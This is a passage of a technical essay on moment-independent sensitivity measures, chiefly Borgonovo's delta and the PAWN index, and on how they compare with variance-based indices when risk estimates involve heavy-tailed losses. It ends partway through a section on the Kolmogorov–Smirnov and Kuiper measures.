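# Moment-independent sensitivity measures for heavy-tailed risk estimates

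## Sensitivity analysis and heavy-tailed losses

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each uncertain quantity that goes into a model contributes to the uncertainty of the result that comes out. Engineers apply it to flood defences and nuclear plants, insurers to hurricane losses, and they usually want something practical from it: to find out which quantity deserves more research or more protection. A sensitivity measure gives every input a score, and the scores put the inputs in order. The most common measures divide up the variance of the output. Moment-independent measures, which grew out of work on nuclear safety in the 1990s, compare the whole probability distribution of the output before and after an input becomes known. (A moment is the average of some power of a quantity. The mean is the first moment, and the variance comes from the first two.)

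The choice of sensitivity measure matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare losses are enormous compared with ordinary ones. Losses from wars, pandemics and earthquakes are like this. Analysts mostly want to know which inputs drive the rare, very large losses, but an input can rank high on a standard measure without driving them.

### From inputs to a distribution of losses

A quantitative risk model is a function, Y = g(X_1, ..., X_d), that turns d inputs into one output. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses a simplified model of a river and a dyke as an example. The output is the year's highest water level relative to the top of the dyke, and the eight inputs include the peak flow, the width of the river and the height of the dyke. Next year's peak flow is unknown, so the model gives it a skewed probability distribution between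 500 and 3,000 cubic metres per second. The height of the dyke is an undecided design choice and has a uniform distribution between 7 and 9 metres.

Monte Carlo simulation carries these distributions through the model by drawing one value for each input, running the model, recording Y, and repeating this thousands of times. The recorded values approximate the distribution of Y without an algebraic derivation. *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), a guide to the method, covers models with any number of inputs and a single output, which is also the usual setting for sensitivity analysis.

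The cumulative distribution F(y) is the probability that Y is at most y. In a simulation, it is the fraction of runs at or below y. The density f(y) is the slope of F, and the area under f between two values is the probability that Y falls between them. A quantile converts a probability to a value. For example, the 0.99 quantile is the loss that 99% of outcomes do not exceed. If the analyst holds one input X_i at a value x and lets the others vary, the simulation gives the conditional distribution of Y given X_i = x. The sensitivity measures discussed here all compare conditional distributions with the unconditional one.

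### First-order and total indices

Variance-based measures start from an identity:

V(Y) = V(E[Y|X_i]) + E[V(Y|X_i)]

E stands for an average, V for a variance, and the bar for "given". E[V(Y|X_i)] is the variance an analyst should expect to be left with after learning the true value of X_i, so V(E[Y|X_i]) is the expected reduction. Dividing that reduction by the starting variance gives the first-order index:

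S_i = V(E[Y|X_i]) / V(Y)

Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, describe the index S_i in terms of a bet. An analyst can learn the true value of one input and must pick the input whose value would reduce the output variance most. The best choice is the input with the highest S_i. The index measures the average reduction over the values the input might take, and the reduction for any single value may be quite different.

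The total index covers the opposite situation, in which the analyst knows everything except X_i. Writing X_~i for all the other inputs,

S_Ti = E[V(Y|X_~i)] / V(Y)

The total-effect index of X_i is the expected share of the output variance that remains when only X_i is uncertain. If it is zero, the analyst can fix X_i at any value without changing the output.

Suppose a company's annual loss is the sum of storm damage and fire damage, which are independent and have standard deviations of 4 million and 3 million. The variances add up to 16 + 9 = 25, so storm damage has a first-order index of 16/25 = 0.64 and fire damage has one of 9/25 = 0.36. The total indices are the same, because in a sum neither input alters the effect of the other.

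First-order and total indices differ when the loss is a product of its inputs. Suppose the loss is the number of accidents times the cost per accident, and the two are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in suitable units. The variance of the product is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Learning either input removes 1 of those 3 on average, so both first-order indices are 1/3. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the inputs, which exists only because they are multiplied. Total indices include this interaction, so both equal 2/3. A large gap between an input's two indices suggests that it acts mainly in combination with others.

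This decomposition requires independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the values of the indices depend on the order in which the analyst lists the inputs, a 1998 result by Bedford that Borgonovo and colleagues cite. The indices also take many model runs to estimate. According to Iooss and Lemaître, estimating the index of one input to within 10% usually takes around 10,000 runs.

### When variance is enough

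Variance adequately summarizes uncertainty in two cases, according to Emanuele Borgonovo, who takes them from a finance textbook by Huang and Litzenberger. In the first, the output is normally distributed, so its mean and variance determine the whole distribution. In the second, the decision-maker has quadratic utility. If a loss of y has disutility y + by², for example, the expected disutility is E[Y] + b(V(Y) + E[Y]²), which depends only on the mean and variance. *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure* (Borgonovo, 2007) argues that outside these cases, the input that reduces variance most need not be the one that most affects what the decision-maker believes about the output.

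The complaint was not new. Saltelli, who did much to establish variance-based methods, had acknowledged that they implicitly assume variance is enough to describe how the output varies. Helton and Davis had pointed out that reducing the full distribution to any single moment loses detail.

Borgonovo and colleagues give an example in which learning the value of an input increases the output variance. The model is Y = e^(X_1) · |sin X_2|, where X_1 and X_2 are independent normal inputs with means 1 and 2, respectively, and variance 1. Direct calculation gives an output variance of about 20.6. If the analyst learns that X_2 = 1, the variance rises to about 24.4, even though only X_1 is still uncertain. Using variance to measure uncertainty therefore implies that the analyst is less certain about Y after learning X_2.

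They also use a standard test case, the Ishigami function:

Y = sin X_1 + 7 sin² X_2 + 0.1 X_3⁴ sin X_1

All three inputs are uniform between −π and π. The average of sin X_1 is zero, so E[Y|X_3] does not depend on X_3, and the first-order index of X_3 is zero. But fixing X_3 visibly changes the density of Y.

Neither example rules out variance-based analysis. Fixing X_2 at one value raises the variance from 20.6 to 24.4, but the average over all values of X_2 cannot exceed the original variance. The total index does detect X_3 in the Ishigami function, because X_3 acts through its interaction with X_1. A more basic problem is that variance describes skewed outputs poorly. Dell'Oca, Riva and Guadagnini (2017) raise this problem in *Moment-based metrics for global sensitivity analysis of hydrological systems* for water models, whose outputs are often highly skewed with long tails. Heavy tails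 make it worse, because the variance may not exist.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

Nair, Wierman and Zwart complain in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that different fields use "heavy-tailed" to mean different things. They define a loss Y as heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0, the ratio of P(Y > y) to e^(−μy) grows without limit as y increases. This means the probability of exceeding y shrinks more slowly than it would under any exponential distribution.

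For many heavy-tailed distributions, P(Y > t) falls roughly as t^(−a) for large t. The number a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold halves the chance of exceeding it when a = 1 and cuts it to an eighth when a = 3. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no such index. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed by the definition above, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power and all its moments are finite.

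The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, with P(Y > y) = (m/y)^a for every y above a smallest loss m. Its density is a·m^a·y^(−a−1). To find the mean, multiply by y and integrate, stopping for the moment at some large value c:

a·m^a × (integral of y^(−a) from m to c)

For a Pareto loss Y with minimum m and tail index a, the integral for the mean, taken up to a cutoff c, converges to am/(a − 1) as c grows if a is above 1. If a = 1, the integral is m·ln(c/m), which grows without limit, and if a is below 1, it grows faster, like c^(1−a). The mean is therefore infinite for any tail index of 1 or less. The variance depends on the mean of Y², which adds a power of y to the integral, so the variance is infinite for a tail index of 2 or less. For example, a Pareto loss with a = 1.5 has a mean of 3m but infinite variance. Chen and Wang (2024) state the general rule in *Infinite-mean models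 in risk management* that the nth moment is infinite exactly when a is n or less.

Tail indices this low are common in the literature on disasters. Chen and Wang collect published estimates, mostly for financial losses. Hanson (2007) does the same for natural and man-made catastrophes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*.

| Loss | Estimated tail index | Collected by |
|---|---|---|
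| Deaths from whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | Hanson |
| Deaths in wars | 0.41 | Hanson |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Losses from nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Deaths in floods | 1.35 | Hanson |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 | Hanson |

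Every entry is below 2, which taken literally means that none of these losses has a finite variance and several have an infinite mean. The estimates are rough. For example, Hanson reports 0.41 for both deaths and dollar losses from earthquakes, which is outside the range that Chen and Wang quote.

Real losses are finite, because money and people are limited. Chen and Wang accept this but still defend infinite-mean models on the ground that they often fit the data better. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions, though, that no one can be certain a given dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution. Capping the loss makes every moment finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. For a Pareto loss with a = 0.5 and m = 1, the mean is 199 if losses are capped at 10,000 and 1,999 if they are capped at a million. The analyst's guess about the worst possible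 case changes the mean tenfold, although 99% of outcomes are the same in both versions.

The first-order index divides by the output variance V(Y), so it is undefined when V(Y) is infinite. Software will still return a value, because any finite sample has a finite variance. That value depends on the few largest draws and may not converge as more runs are added.

### Expected catastrophic loss

When a few outcomes dominate, it helps to split the mean at a threshold t. The expected catastrophic loss is the part that comes from outcomes above it:

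E[Y; Y above t] = P(Y > t) × E[Y | Y > t]

This differs from the average size of a catastrophe, E[Y | Y > t], because it also accounts for the probability of a catastrophe. Adding the expected loss from outcomes at or below t gives the overall mean.

For a Pareto loss with tail index a above 1, the worst fraction p of outcomes supplies a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the mean. At a = 1.1, the worst fifth supplies 86% of the mean, the worst 1% supplies 66%, and the worst one in a million supplies 28%. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports the same 86% figure for the share of wealth held by the richest fifth of Americans. A simulation of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of containing even one of the one-in-a-million outcomes, so a typical simulation of that size will miss more than a quarter of the expected loss, without any sign of this in its results. At a = 1.5, the worst 1%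 supplies only 22% of the mean.

If the tail index is 1 or less, the expected catastrophic loss is infinite for every threshold, so the calculation needs a ceiling. Hanson uses the world's population as the ceiling and concludes that most expected deaths from wars, earthquakes, hurricanes and plagues come from events that would kill a large fraction of humanity. He acknowledges that this conclusion relies on extrapolation. The data contain no event of that size, the estimated powers hold only over the observed range, and some researchers think a lognormal curve may fit as well. If the true tail thins out before it reaches such events, they account for fewer expected deaths than the power law implies.

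### Three questions about an input

An analyst who asks which input matters most could mean any of the following.

- How much of the output's variance does the input explain? The first-order and total indices are built for this. Deviations from the mean count by their square, so large losses weigh heavily, but a surprisingly small loss counts too.
- How far does knowing the input shift the whole distribution? Here the analyst measures a distance between the conditional and unconditional distributions and averages it over the values of the input. Borgonovo's delta, for example, is half the expected area between the two densities. Moving 1% of the probability from one range of losses to another counts the same whether the losses are trivial or ruinous.
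- How much does the input change the tail? The quantity to watch is P(Y > t | X_i = x), or the expected catastrophic loss given X_i = x, and how much it varies with x. What happens below t is irrelevant.

A single input can rank first on every sensitivity measure, and in well-behaved models it often does. But the measures describe different features of the output, and which one to use depends on the decision. A firm that wants a steady annual budget has reason to care about variance, while a regulator who wants to prevent a core meltdown cares about the tail and gains little from an accurate picture of ordinary operating losses.

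Dell'Oca and colleagues make a similar separation. They object that whole-distribution measures compress everything into one number, which hides how the distribution's shape has changed, and they ask separately which input most affects its asymmetry and its tails. To answer this, they add indices for skewness and kurtosis, which are built from the third and fourth moments. These indices are sensible for many hydrological models but help little with the losses in the table above, because the third moment is finite only when the tail index is above 3, and the fourth only when it is above 4.

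### From variance to whole distributions

These measures come largely from the study of fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine to cause an accident, the "top event". Bier's 1983 MIT doctoral thesis, *A measure of uncertainty importance for components in fault trees*, was an early attempt to rank components by their contribution to the uncertainty about that event. Between 1986 and 1990, Ronald Iman and Stephen Hora developed the variance measure that most later work starts from, V(Y) − E[V(Y|X_i)]. Dividing it by V(Y) gives the first-order index, which ranks inputs identically.

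*A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance* (Iman and Hora, 1990) considers a variance-based measure alongside two alternatives: the same measure applied to the logarithm of the accident frequency, and a measure based on shifts in the quantiles. Taking logarithms solves the problem of infinite variance. The logarithm of a Pareto variable with tail index a has variance 1/a², which is finite for every tail index. But taking logarithms also changes what is being measured, because on a log scale the step from one million to two million is as large as the step from one billion to two billion.

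The idea that importance should reflect the change in the entire output distribution was in print by the same year, in a Korean conference paper, *Derivation of uncertainty importance measure and its application* (1990). Park and Ahn gave it a widely cited form in 1994. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory:

integral of f(y) · ln( f(y) / f(y|x) ) dy

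Borgonovo and colleagues point out that the formula fails when fixing an input makes some outputs impossible, because the conditional density there is zero and the formula divides by it. In the Ishigami function, any value of X_1 between 0 and π rules out negative outputs, although the unconditional output can fall to about −10.7. This is a serious limitation because conditioning changes the range of the output in many risk models.

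Han, Tak and Chun's *A New Measure of Uncertainty Importance Based on Distributional Sensitivity Analysis* (1996) and Chun, Han and Tak's *An uncertainty importance measure using a distance metric* (2000) replace the divergence with a true distance. To calculate the 2000 measure, the analyst takes the difference between the original and new quantiles at each probability level, squares it, averages over all levels, takes the square root, and divides by the original mean. This rules out division by a zero density. Because the differences are in units of loss, a shift among very large losses counts for more than a shift among small ones.

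Both measures still required the analyst to choose a specific change in advance, such as fixing an input at one value or narrowing its range. But the input's true value is unknown, and a different choice can give a different ranking. Borgonovo (2006), in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance*, reported that variance-based and moment-independent measures agreed on which inputs did not matter but could disagree about the most important ones. His delta, published the following year, removes the need to choose a change by averaging the shift over every value the input might take, weighted by probability.

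## Borgonovo's delta

Delta is the average distance between the output's initial density and the density it would have if the true value of one input were known. Borgonovo introduced the measure in a 2007 paper and defined it to work for both correlated inputs and skewed outputs.

### Building the measure

Let every input vary, and call the resulting output density f(y). Now fix X_i at some value x, let the others vary, and call the new density f(y|x). If the analyst draws both curves on the same axes, the area between them shows how far fixing the input has moved the distribution:

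s(x) = integral of |f(y) − f(y|x)| dy

Each curve encloses an area of 1, so s(x) is 0 when the curves coincide and 2 when they do not overlap at all. The true value of X_i is unknown, so the next step is to average s(x) over the distribution of X_i. Halving the average puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

δ_i = ½ E[s(X_i)]

For example, suppose a loss is Y = 0.5X + U, where X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and U is uniform between 0 and 1, independently of X. If X = 0, the loss is uniform on (0, 1). If X = 1, it is uniform on (0.5, 1.5). The unconditional density of Y is the average of these two densities, which is 0.5 between 0 and 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 between 1 and 1.5.

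Learning that X = 0 raises the density from 0.5 to 1 on the lowest stretch, leaves it unchanged in the middle, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0 on the highest stretch. The two densities differ by 0.5 over a total length of 1, so the area between them is 0.5. By symmetry, learning that X = 1 gives the same area. The average shift is therefore 0.5, and the delta of X is half that, 0.25.

The first-order index of X is about 0.43, higher than its delta of 0.25. The conditional means are 0.5 and 1, which have a variance of 0.0625, and each uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The total variance is about 0.146, so S = 0.0625/0.146 ≈ 0.43. The two values can differ because the first-order index is a share of variance, while delta is half the average area between the conditional and unconditional densities.

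### Delta as a change in probability

Statisticians call half the area between two densities the total variation distance. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. *Worst-case bias of the independence assumption for functions of two ordinal variables* (2026) also uses this definition. The two quantities are equal because the set of outcomes where the new density is higher than the old one gains the most probability of any event. Both densities have a total area of 1, so the remaining outcomes lose as much probability as this set gains, and the gain is half the area between the curves.

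In the example, the event "Y is below 1" has probability 0.75 before the analyst learns anything and probability 1 after learning that X = 0. No event changes by more than that 0.25. In general,

δ_i = E[d_TV(Y, Y|X_i)]

where d_TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of Y and its distribution given X_i. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, take this as the definition, because it also covers outputs that have no density, such as a variable that only records whether a system failed.

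They also write delta as a single distance between the joint distribution of (X_i, Y) and that of (X_i, Y'), where Y' has the same distribution as Y but is independent of X_i. Delta thus measures statistical dependence, and it is symmetric, so the delta of X_i for Y equals the delta of Y for X_i.

### Range, zero and groups of inputs

Delta lies between 0 and 1 because each shift lies between 0 and 2. It is zero exactly when the output is independent of the input. Under independence, f(y|x) equals f(y) for every x, so all the shifts are zero. Conversely, shifts cannot be negative, so their average can be zero only if the output's density is the same for almost every value of the input, which is what independence means. The first-order index can be zero even when the output depends on the input, as it was for X_3 in the Ishigami function.

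An input with a delta of zero can still affect the output through its interaction with other inputs. Suppose Y is the fractional part of X_1 + X_2, where X_1 and X_2 are independent and uniform on (0, 1). Y is uniform on (0, 1) whatever the value of X_1, so the delta of X_1 is zero, and so is that of X_2. Yet together they determine Y completely, and each has a total index of 1. An analyst who wants to drop inputs from a model should therefore check the total index too.

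The definition extends to groups of inputs if the analyst fixes them together. Fixing every input reduces the output to a single value. A single point does not overlap with a continuous density, so the shift is 2 and the joint delta of all the inputs is 1.

A single input can also have a delta of 1 without determining the output. In the first example, learning that U = 0.3 leaves only two possible losses, 0.3 and 0.8. Under the original density, those two points have probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1. The same holds for every other value of U, so the delta of U is 1, even though X remains unknown and the first-order index of U is 0.57. *A novel characterization and new simple tests of multivariate independence using copulas* (2019) mentions a common complaint that total variation is "too strong to be useful", while defending it for testing independence. The delta of U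 illustrates the complaint. This rarely happens in risk models with many continuous inputs, but it can happen in models with a few discrete scenarios.

For two inputs, Borgonovo gives the bounds

δ_i ≤ δ_ij ≤ δ_i + δ_j|i

Here δ_ij is the delta of the pair, and δ_j|i is half the expected area between the density given X_i and the density given both inputs. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance from the original density to the density given both inputs is at most the sum of the distances from each to the density given X_i. The lower bound holds because the density given X_i is an average of the densities given both inputs, and averaging can cancel some of their differences from the original density. If X_j has no effect on the output, δ_ij equals δ_i. In the fractional-part example, δ_1 is 0 and δ_12 is 1, so the whole distance comes from conditioning on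 X_2 once X_1 is known.

### Correlated inputs

The definition of delta does not require the inputs to be independent. Delta depends only on the joint distribution of X_i and Y, so its value is unambiguous even when the inputs are correlated, unlike the terms of the variance decomposition.

In *Quantile based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Song (2016) computed both kinds of measure for Y = X_1·X_3 + X_2·X_4 with normal inputs. X_1 and X_2 have mean zero and a correlation of 0.3, and X_3 and X_4 have a correlation of −0.3.

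| Input | Delta | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| X_2 | 0.301 | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| X_3 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.192 |
| X_4 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.108 |

The first-order indices of X_3 and X_4 are zero because the expected output is zero whatever values these inputs take. Both inputs still affect the spread of the output, and delta reflects this. The total index of X_1 is lower than its first-order index, which cannot happen with independent inputs, so the difference is hard to interpret as interaction.

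Delta, too, can be misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose the model is Y = X_1, and X_2 is another normal variable with a correlation of 0.71 with X_1. X_2 does not appear in the model, but its delta is 0.31 because learning X_2 gives the analyst information about X_1. This result is useful for deciding what to measure, since X_2 can substitute for X_1 if X_1 is hard to observe, but misleading for deciding what to change, since altering X_2 would not affect the loss. Derennes and colleagues also warn that results for correlated inputs can be difficult to interpret. They suggest combining delta with Shapley effects, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

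### Transformation invariance

Delta stays the same if the analyst replaces the output with its logarithm, or with any other increasing function of it, because rescaling relabels outcomes without changing their probabilities. For example, "the loss is above one million dollars" and "the base-10 logarithm of the loss is above 6" are the same event. Since no event's probability changes, the largest difference in probability, on which delta is based, does not change either.

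A formula that Derennes and colleagues use for estimation makes the same point. Replace each value of X_i by its percentile u and each value of Y by its percentile v, both between 0 and 1, and let c(u, v) be the joint density of the percentiles, which statisticians call the copula density. It equals 1 everywhere if the two variables are independent, and

δ_i = ½ × (double integral of |c(u, v) − 1| du dv)

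Taking logarithms of the losses does not change their order, so each loss keeps its percentile and delta stays the same. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (2013) points out that variance-based indices are unchanged only by linear changes of scale, such as converting dollars to euros.

Borgonovo and colleagues, who proved the invariance, show how much it can matter using a product of five independent lognormal inputs, each with a log-variance of 1. The logarithm of the product is a sum of five normal variables. Each input has a delta of 0.160 on either scale, but its first-order index is 0.2 for the logarithm and 0.012 for the product. They conclude that an analyst who relied on expected variance reduction would see almost no value in learning any one input. However, each input's total index for the product is 0.64, because almost all of the product's variance comes from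 interactions.

Because of its invariance, delta can also be used when the variance is infinite. For a Pareto loss with a tail index of 0.6, delta exists and equals the delta of the log loss. The same property means that delta does not depend on how large the losses are. Multiplying the largest 1% of them by a thousand would not change it. Invariance therefore does not guarantee that delta can identify the inputs behind the worst losses.

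### Exact values, and why they do not add up to one

When a model has no interactions, the first-order indices of independent inputs add up to 1, but their deltas do not, even if the model simply adds the inputs together.

Borgonovo and colleagues derived exact values for four families of models. They found the points where the conditional and unconditional densities cross, then took the difference between the two cumulative distributions at those points. The sum of two inputs that are uniform on (0, 1) is a simple example. Given X_1 = x, the output lies between x and x + 1 with density 1, which is at least as high as its unconditional density there. Unconditionally, the output has a probability of x²/2 of falling below this interval and (1 − x)²/2 of falling above it. The total variation distance is the sum of these two probabilities, and its average over x is 1/6 + 1/6, so each input has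 a delta of 1/3. The first-order indices are both 1/2.

Because delta is transformation-invariant, it is the same for a sum of n standard normal inputs as for a product of n lognormal inputs with log-variance 1. The last column below uses the paper's formula for the first-order index because some of the paper's printed values for seven or more inputs do not match that formula.

| Number of inputs | Delta of each input | Sum of deltas | First-order index, sum of normals | First-order index, product of lognormals |
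|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 1.07 | 0.1 | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 0.01 | effectively 0 |

The deltas add up to less than 1 for a few inputs and more than 1 for many. Each delta measures a shift from the original density, not from the density that remains after the analyst has learned the other inputs. With two normal inputs, learning X_1 moves the distribution by 0.306 on average. Learning X_2 afterwards reduces the remaining distribution to a single point, which is a shift of 1 rather than another 0.306. With many inputs, learning one moves the mean of the output by about 1/√n of its standard deviation, and delta is roughly 1/(π√n). The n deltas then add up to about √n/π, which grows without limit.

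The remaining family has the output X_1/(X_1 + X_2), where both inputs follow the same gamma distribution. As the shape parameter rises from 1 to 50, each input's delta falls from 0.33 to 0.307, while its first-order index rises from 0.478 to 0.5. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions even in a well-behaved model.

### The 2007 tests

Borgonovo first tried delta on the Ishigami function, with a coefficient of 5 on sin² X_2 instead of the more common 7. He ran the model 1,000 times and fitted a logistic curve to the output density. He then drew a value of 1.029 for X_1, ran the model again with X_1 fixed at that value, fitted a beta density, and found an area of 0.638 between the curves. A second draw, 2.84, gave an area of 0.58. He averaged 1,000 such areas and halved the result to get a delta of 0.33 for X_1. Kucherenko and Song later published values for the version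 with a coefficient of 7.

| Input | Delta (5) | First-order (5) | Total (5) | Delta (7) | First-order (7) | Total (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.229 | 0.314 | 0.558 |
| X_2 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| X_3 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.244 |

In the 2007 results, delta ranks X_2 first, while both variance-based indices rank X_1 first. X_3's first-order index is 0.02, which is sampling error around a true value of zero, but its delta is 0.28. Borgonovo took the different top rankings as confirmation of his argument against relying on variance alone.

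With a coefficient of 7, X_2 ranks first by both delta and the first-order index, while X_1 still ranks first by the total index. The disagreement between delta and the first-order index at a coefficient of 5 may still be real. Lowering the coefficient weakens X_2, and X_2's lead at 7 is larger under delta, so the first-order ranking could flip while the delta ranking does not change.

The sizes of the 2007 deltas are harder to trust. They add up to 1.00, from which Borgonovo inferred that the effects of the inputs on the distribution were "separable", his term for deltas that add. The later values add up to 0.71. The coefficient explains some of the difference, and the fitted curves probably do too. At least with a coefficient of 7, the output density has two peaks, so a logistic curve, which has only one, fits it poorly. A poor fit leaves a gap between the two curves even when the input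 has no effect, which inflates delta. The delta of X_3 shows the largest discrepancy.

Borgonovo's other test used a fault tree Iman published in 1987. The probability of the top event is a sum of ten terms, each the product of three of the seven inputs. All the inputs are lognormal with an error factor of 2, meaning the 95th percentile is twice the median. Delta ranked X_6 first at 0.20, followed by X_5 at 0.18 and X_2 at 0.17. The first-order and total indices both ranked X_2 first.

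A larger computation did not reproduce this disagreement. Kucherenko and Song ran the same model with 32,768 quasi-random points, which cover the range of the inputs more evenly than random draws, and found that all their measures, including delta, ranked the seven inputs in the same order, with X_2 first, then X_6 and X_5. The model's formula also supports this order. With the inputs at their means, the terms that contain X_2 make up about 75% of the total, compared with 62% for X_6 and 55% for X_5, and every input has the same relative spread. The original deltas of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.20 were probably too close together to rank reliably with 1,000 runs and fitted curves.

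Borgonovo then raised all the error factors from 2 to 6. The sum of the first-order indices fell from 94% to 57%, so interactions now accounted for a large part of the variance. The sum of the deltas fell only from 99% to 86%, which he read as a sign that the uncertainty still came mainly from individual inputs. But deltas need not add up to 100%, so the 86% doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty comes from individual inputs.

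Transformation invariance better explains why the deltas changed so little. In a pure product of three equally uncertain lognormal inputs, raising the error factors from 2 to 6 lowers the sum of the first-order indices from 83% to 20%. The deltas do not change, because taking logarithms turns the model into a sum in which each input still contributes a third of the variance. Iman's fault tree is a sum of such products, so its deltas should shift somewhat, but far less than its first-order indices.

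In Kucherenko and Song's seven examples, which include a roof truss and a model of metal fatigue, delta never reversed the order given by the first-order index. The only difference was that delta separated some inputs that the index had tied. None of these outputs has infinite variance, so the agreement is weak evidence about the heaviest tails. But it suggests that the two rankings differ less often in ordinary engineering models than the 2007 tests implied.

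### Is a distance harder to interpret than a share of variance?

Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, consider moment-independent measures better suited to skewed and heavy-tailed outputs, but less intuitive because the result is a statistical distance. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) points out that the first-order index is easy to put into plain English. An engineer can tell a client that a study of soil strength should remove 40% of the variance, but a distance of 0.2 is harder for the client to interpret.

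Delta is an average total variation distance, so a value of 0.2 means that learning the input changes the probability of the most affected event by 20 percentage points on average. The probability of any event the client cares about, such as exceeding a given budget, therefore changes by at most 20 points on average. This bound is useful for common events but is almost uninformative for a loss with a 1% probability.

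δ can also be explained with a guessing game. A coin flip decides whether an analyst sees an input and output from the same model run or from two unrelated runs. An analyst who knows the distribution of each kind of pair and guesses optimally will be right with probability (1 + δ)/2, which is 50% if the input is irrelevant and 62.5% for X in the two-uniform example.

Judging what counts as a large delta also takes some practice. In a sum of three independent normal inputs with variances of 16, 4 and 1, the first-order indices are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, and the deltas are 0.47, 0.16 and 0.07. An input with a delta near 0.5 can therefore account for most of the output variance.

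*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) raises a more serious difficulty. Variance splits into separate parts for each input and each interaction, and the total variance is a natural quantity to divide by. Delta has no such decomposition, so an interaction index built from deltas may not measure pure interaction. Reading delta as a probability does not solve this problem. In a sum of two standard normal inputs there is no interaction, yet the joint delta is 1 and the individual deltas add up to only 0.61, so the missing 0.39 is not an interaction effect. Borgonovo recommended using delta alongside the variance-based indices, which can show how much of the variance comes from interactions when the inputs are independent.

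## PAWN and other measures built on cumulative distributions

Delta compares densities, but a simulation produces a list of outputs. To get a density from the list, the analyst has to fit a curve or smooth the points, and the result depends on the choice of curve or the amount of smoothing. The curves that Borgonovo fitted in 2007 probably inflated his deltas. A cumulative distribution requires neither choice, because the analyst only has to sort the outputs and count how many lie at or below each value.

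Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener built their 2015 index, PAWN (named from their surnames), on cumulative distributions for this reason. According to the website for SAFE Toolbox, their sensitivity analysis software, PAWN is simpler to compute than other moment-independent methods. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, write that Pianosi and Wagener also wanted an index that is easy to interpret and whose stability the analyst can check.

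### The 2015 algorithm

PAWN uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. Statisticians call this gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and have long used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. To calculate the index of an input X_i, the analyst does the following:

1. Draw all the inputs at random, run the model many times and sort the outputs. This is the unconditional sample, and it gives F(y).
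2. Fix X_i at a value x, draw the other inputs at random and run the model again. This conditional sample gives F(y|x).
3. Find the largest gap between the two curves, KS(x) = max over y of |F(y) − F(y|x)|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n values of X_i, and take the median, mean or maximum of the n gaps.

Each gap is a difference between two probabilities. If KS(x) is 0.2, fixing X_i at x changes the probability that the loss is at most y by 20 percentage points for some value of y.

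The choice of summary in step 4 can change the result a great deal. Suppose an input has no effect over nine tenths of its range, but in the last tenth it pushes every loss above the usual range. The unconditional distribution is 90% ordinary losses and 10% extreme ones. Fixing the input at an ordinary value gives a gap of 0.1, and fixing it in the last tenth gives a gap of 0.9. With ten equally likely conditioning values, the median is 0.1, the mean is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.9. An analyst who worries about rare triggers has a reason to prefer the maximum, though a single unlucky sample can distort it more than the median or mean.

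The 2015 version of PAWN needs new model runs for every input. With eight inputs, ten conditioning values per input and 100 runs per value, the conditional samples alone take 8,000 runs.

### The 2018 version

In 2018, Pianosi and Wagener removed the need for separate runs for each input with a version of PAWN that works from any existing sample of N runs. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli describe the procedure in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2020). The analyst splits the range of X_i into n intervals, each containing about N/n runs, and treats the outputs in each interval as a conditional sample. The unconditional sample can be all N outputs or a random subset about as large as one interval. The analyst reuses the same N runs for every input, so adding inputs to the model doesn't require more runs.

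Conditioning on an interval is less precise than conditioning on a value. An effect that changes sign within a wide interval can average out, but narrowing the intervals leaves fewer runs for each conditional curve and makes it noisier. Noise pushes the index up because the largest gap between two curves cannot be negative. With 1,000 runs and ten intervals, an input with no effect will have a mean PAWN index of about 0.08 if the analyst compares each interval with the whole sample, or about 0.11 if the analyst compares it with a random 100 runs. Pianosi and Wagener advised starting with ten intervals, then trying a few more and a few fewer while staying above five.

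### Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Kuiper and delta

With unlimited model runs, the mean version of PAWN becomes the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure:

β_KS = E[ max over y of |F(y|X_i) − F(y)| ]

The Kuiper measure adds together the largest gap in each direction:

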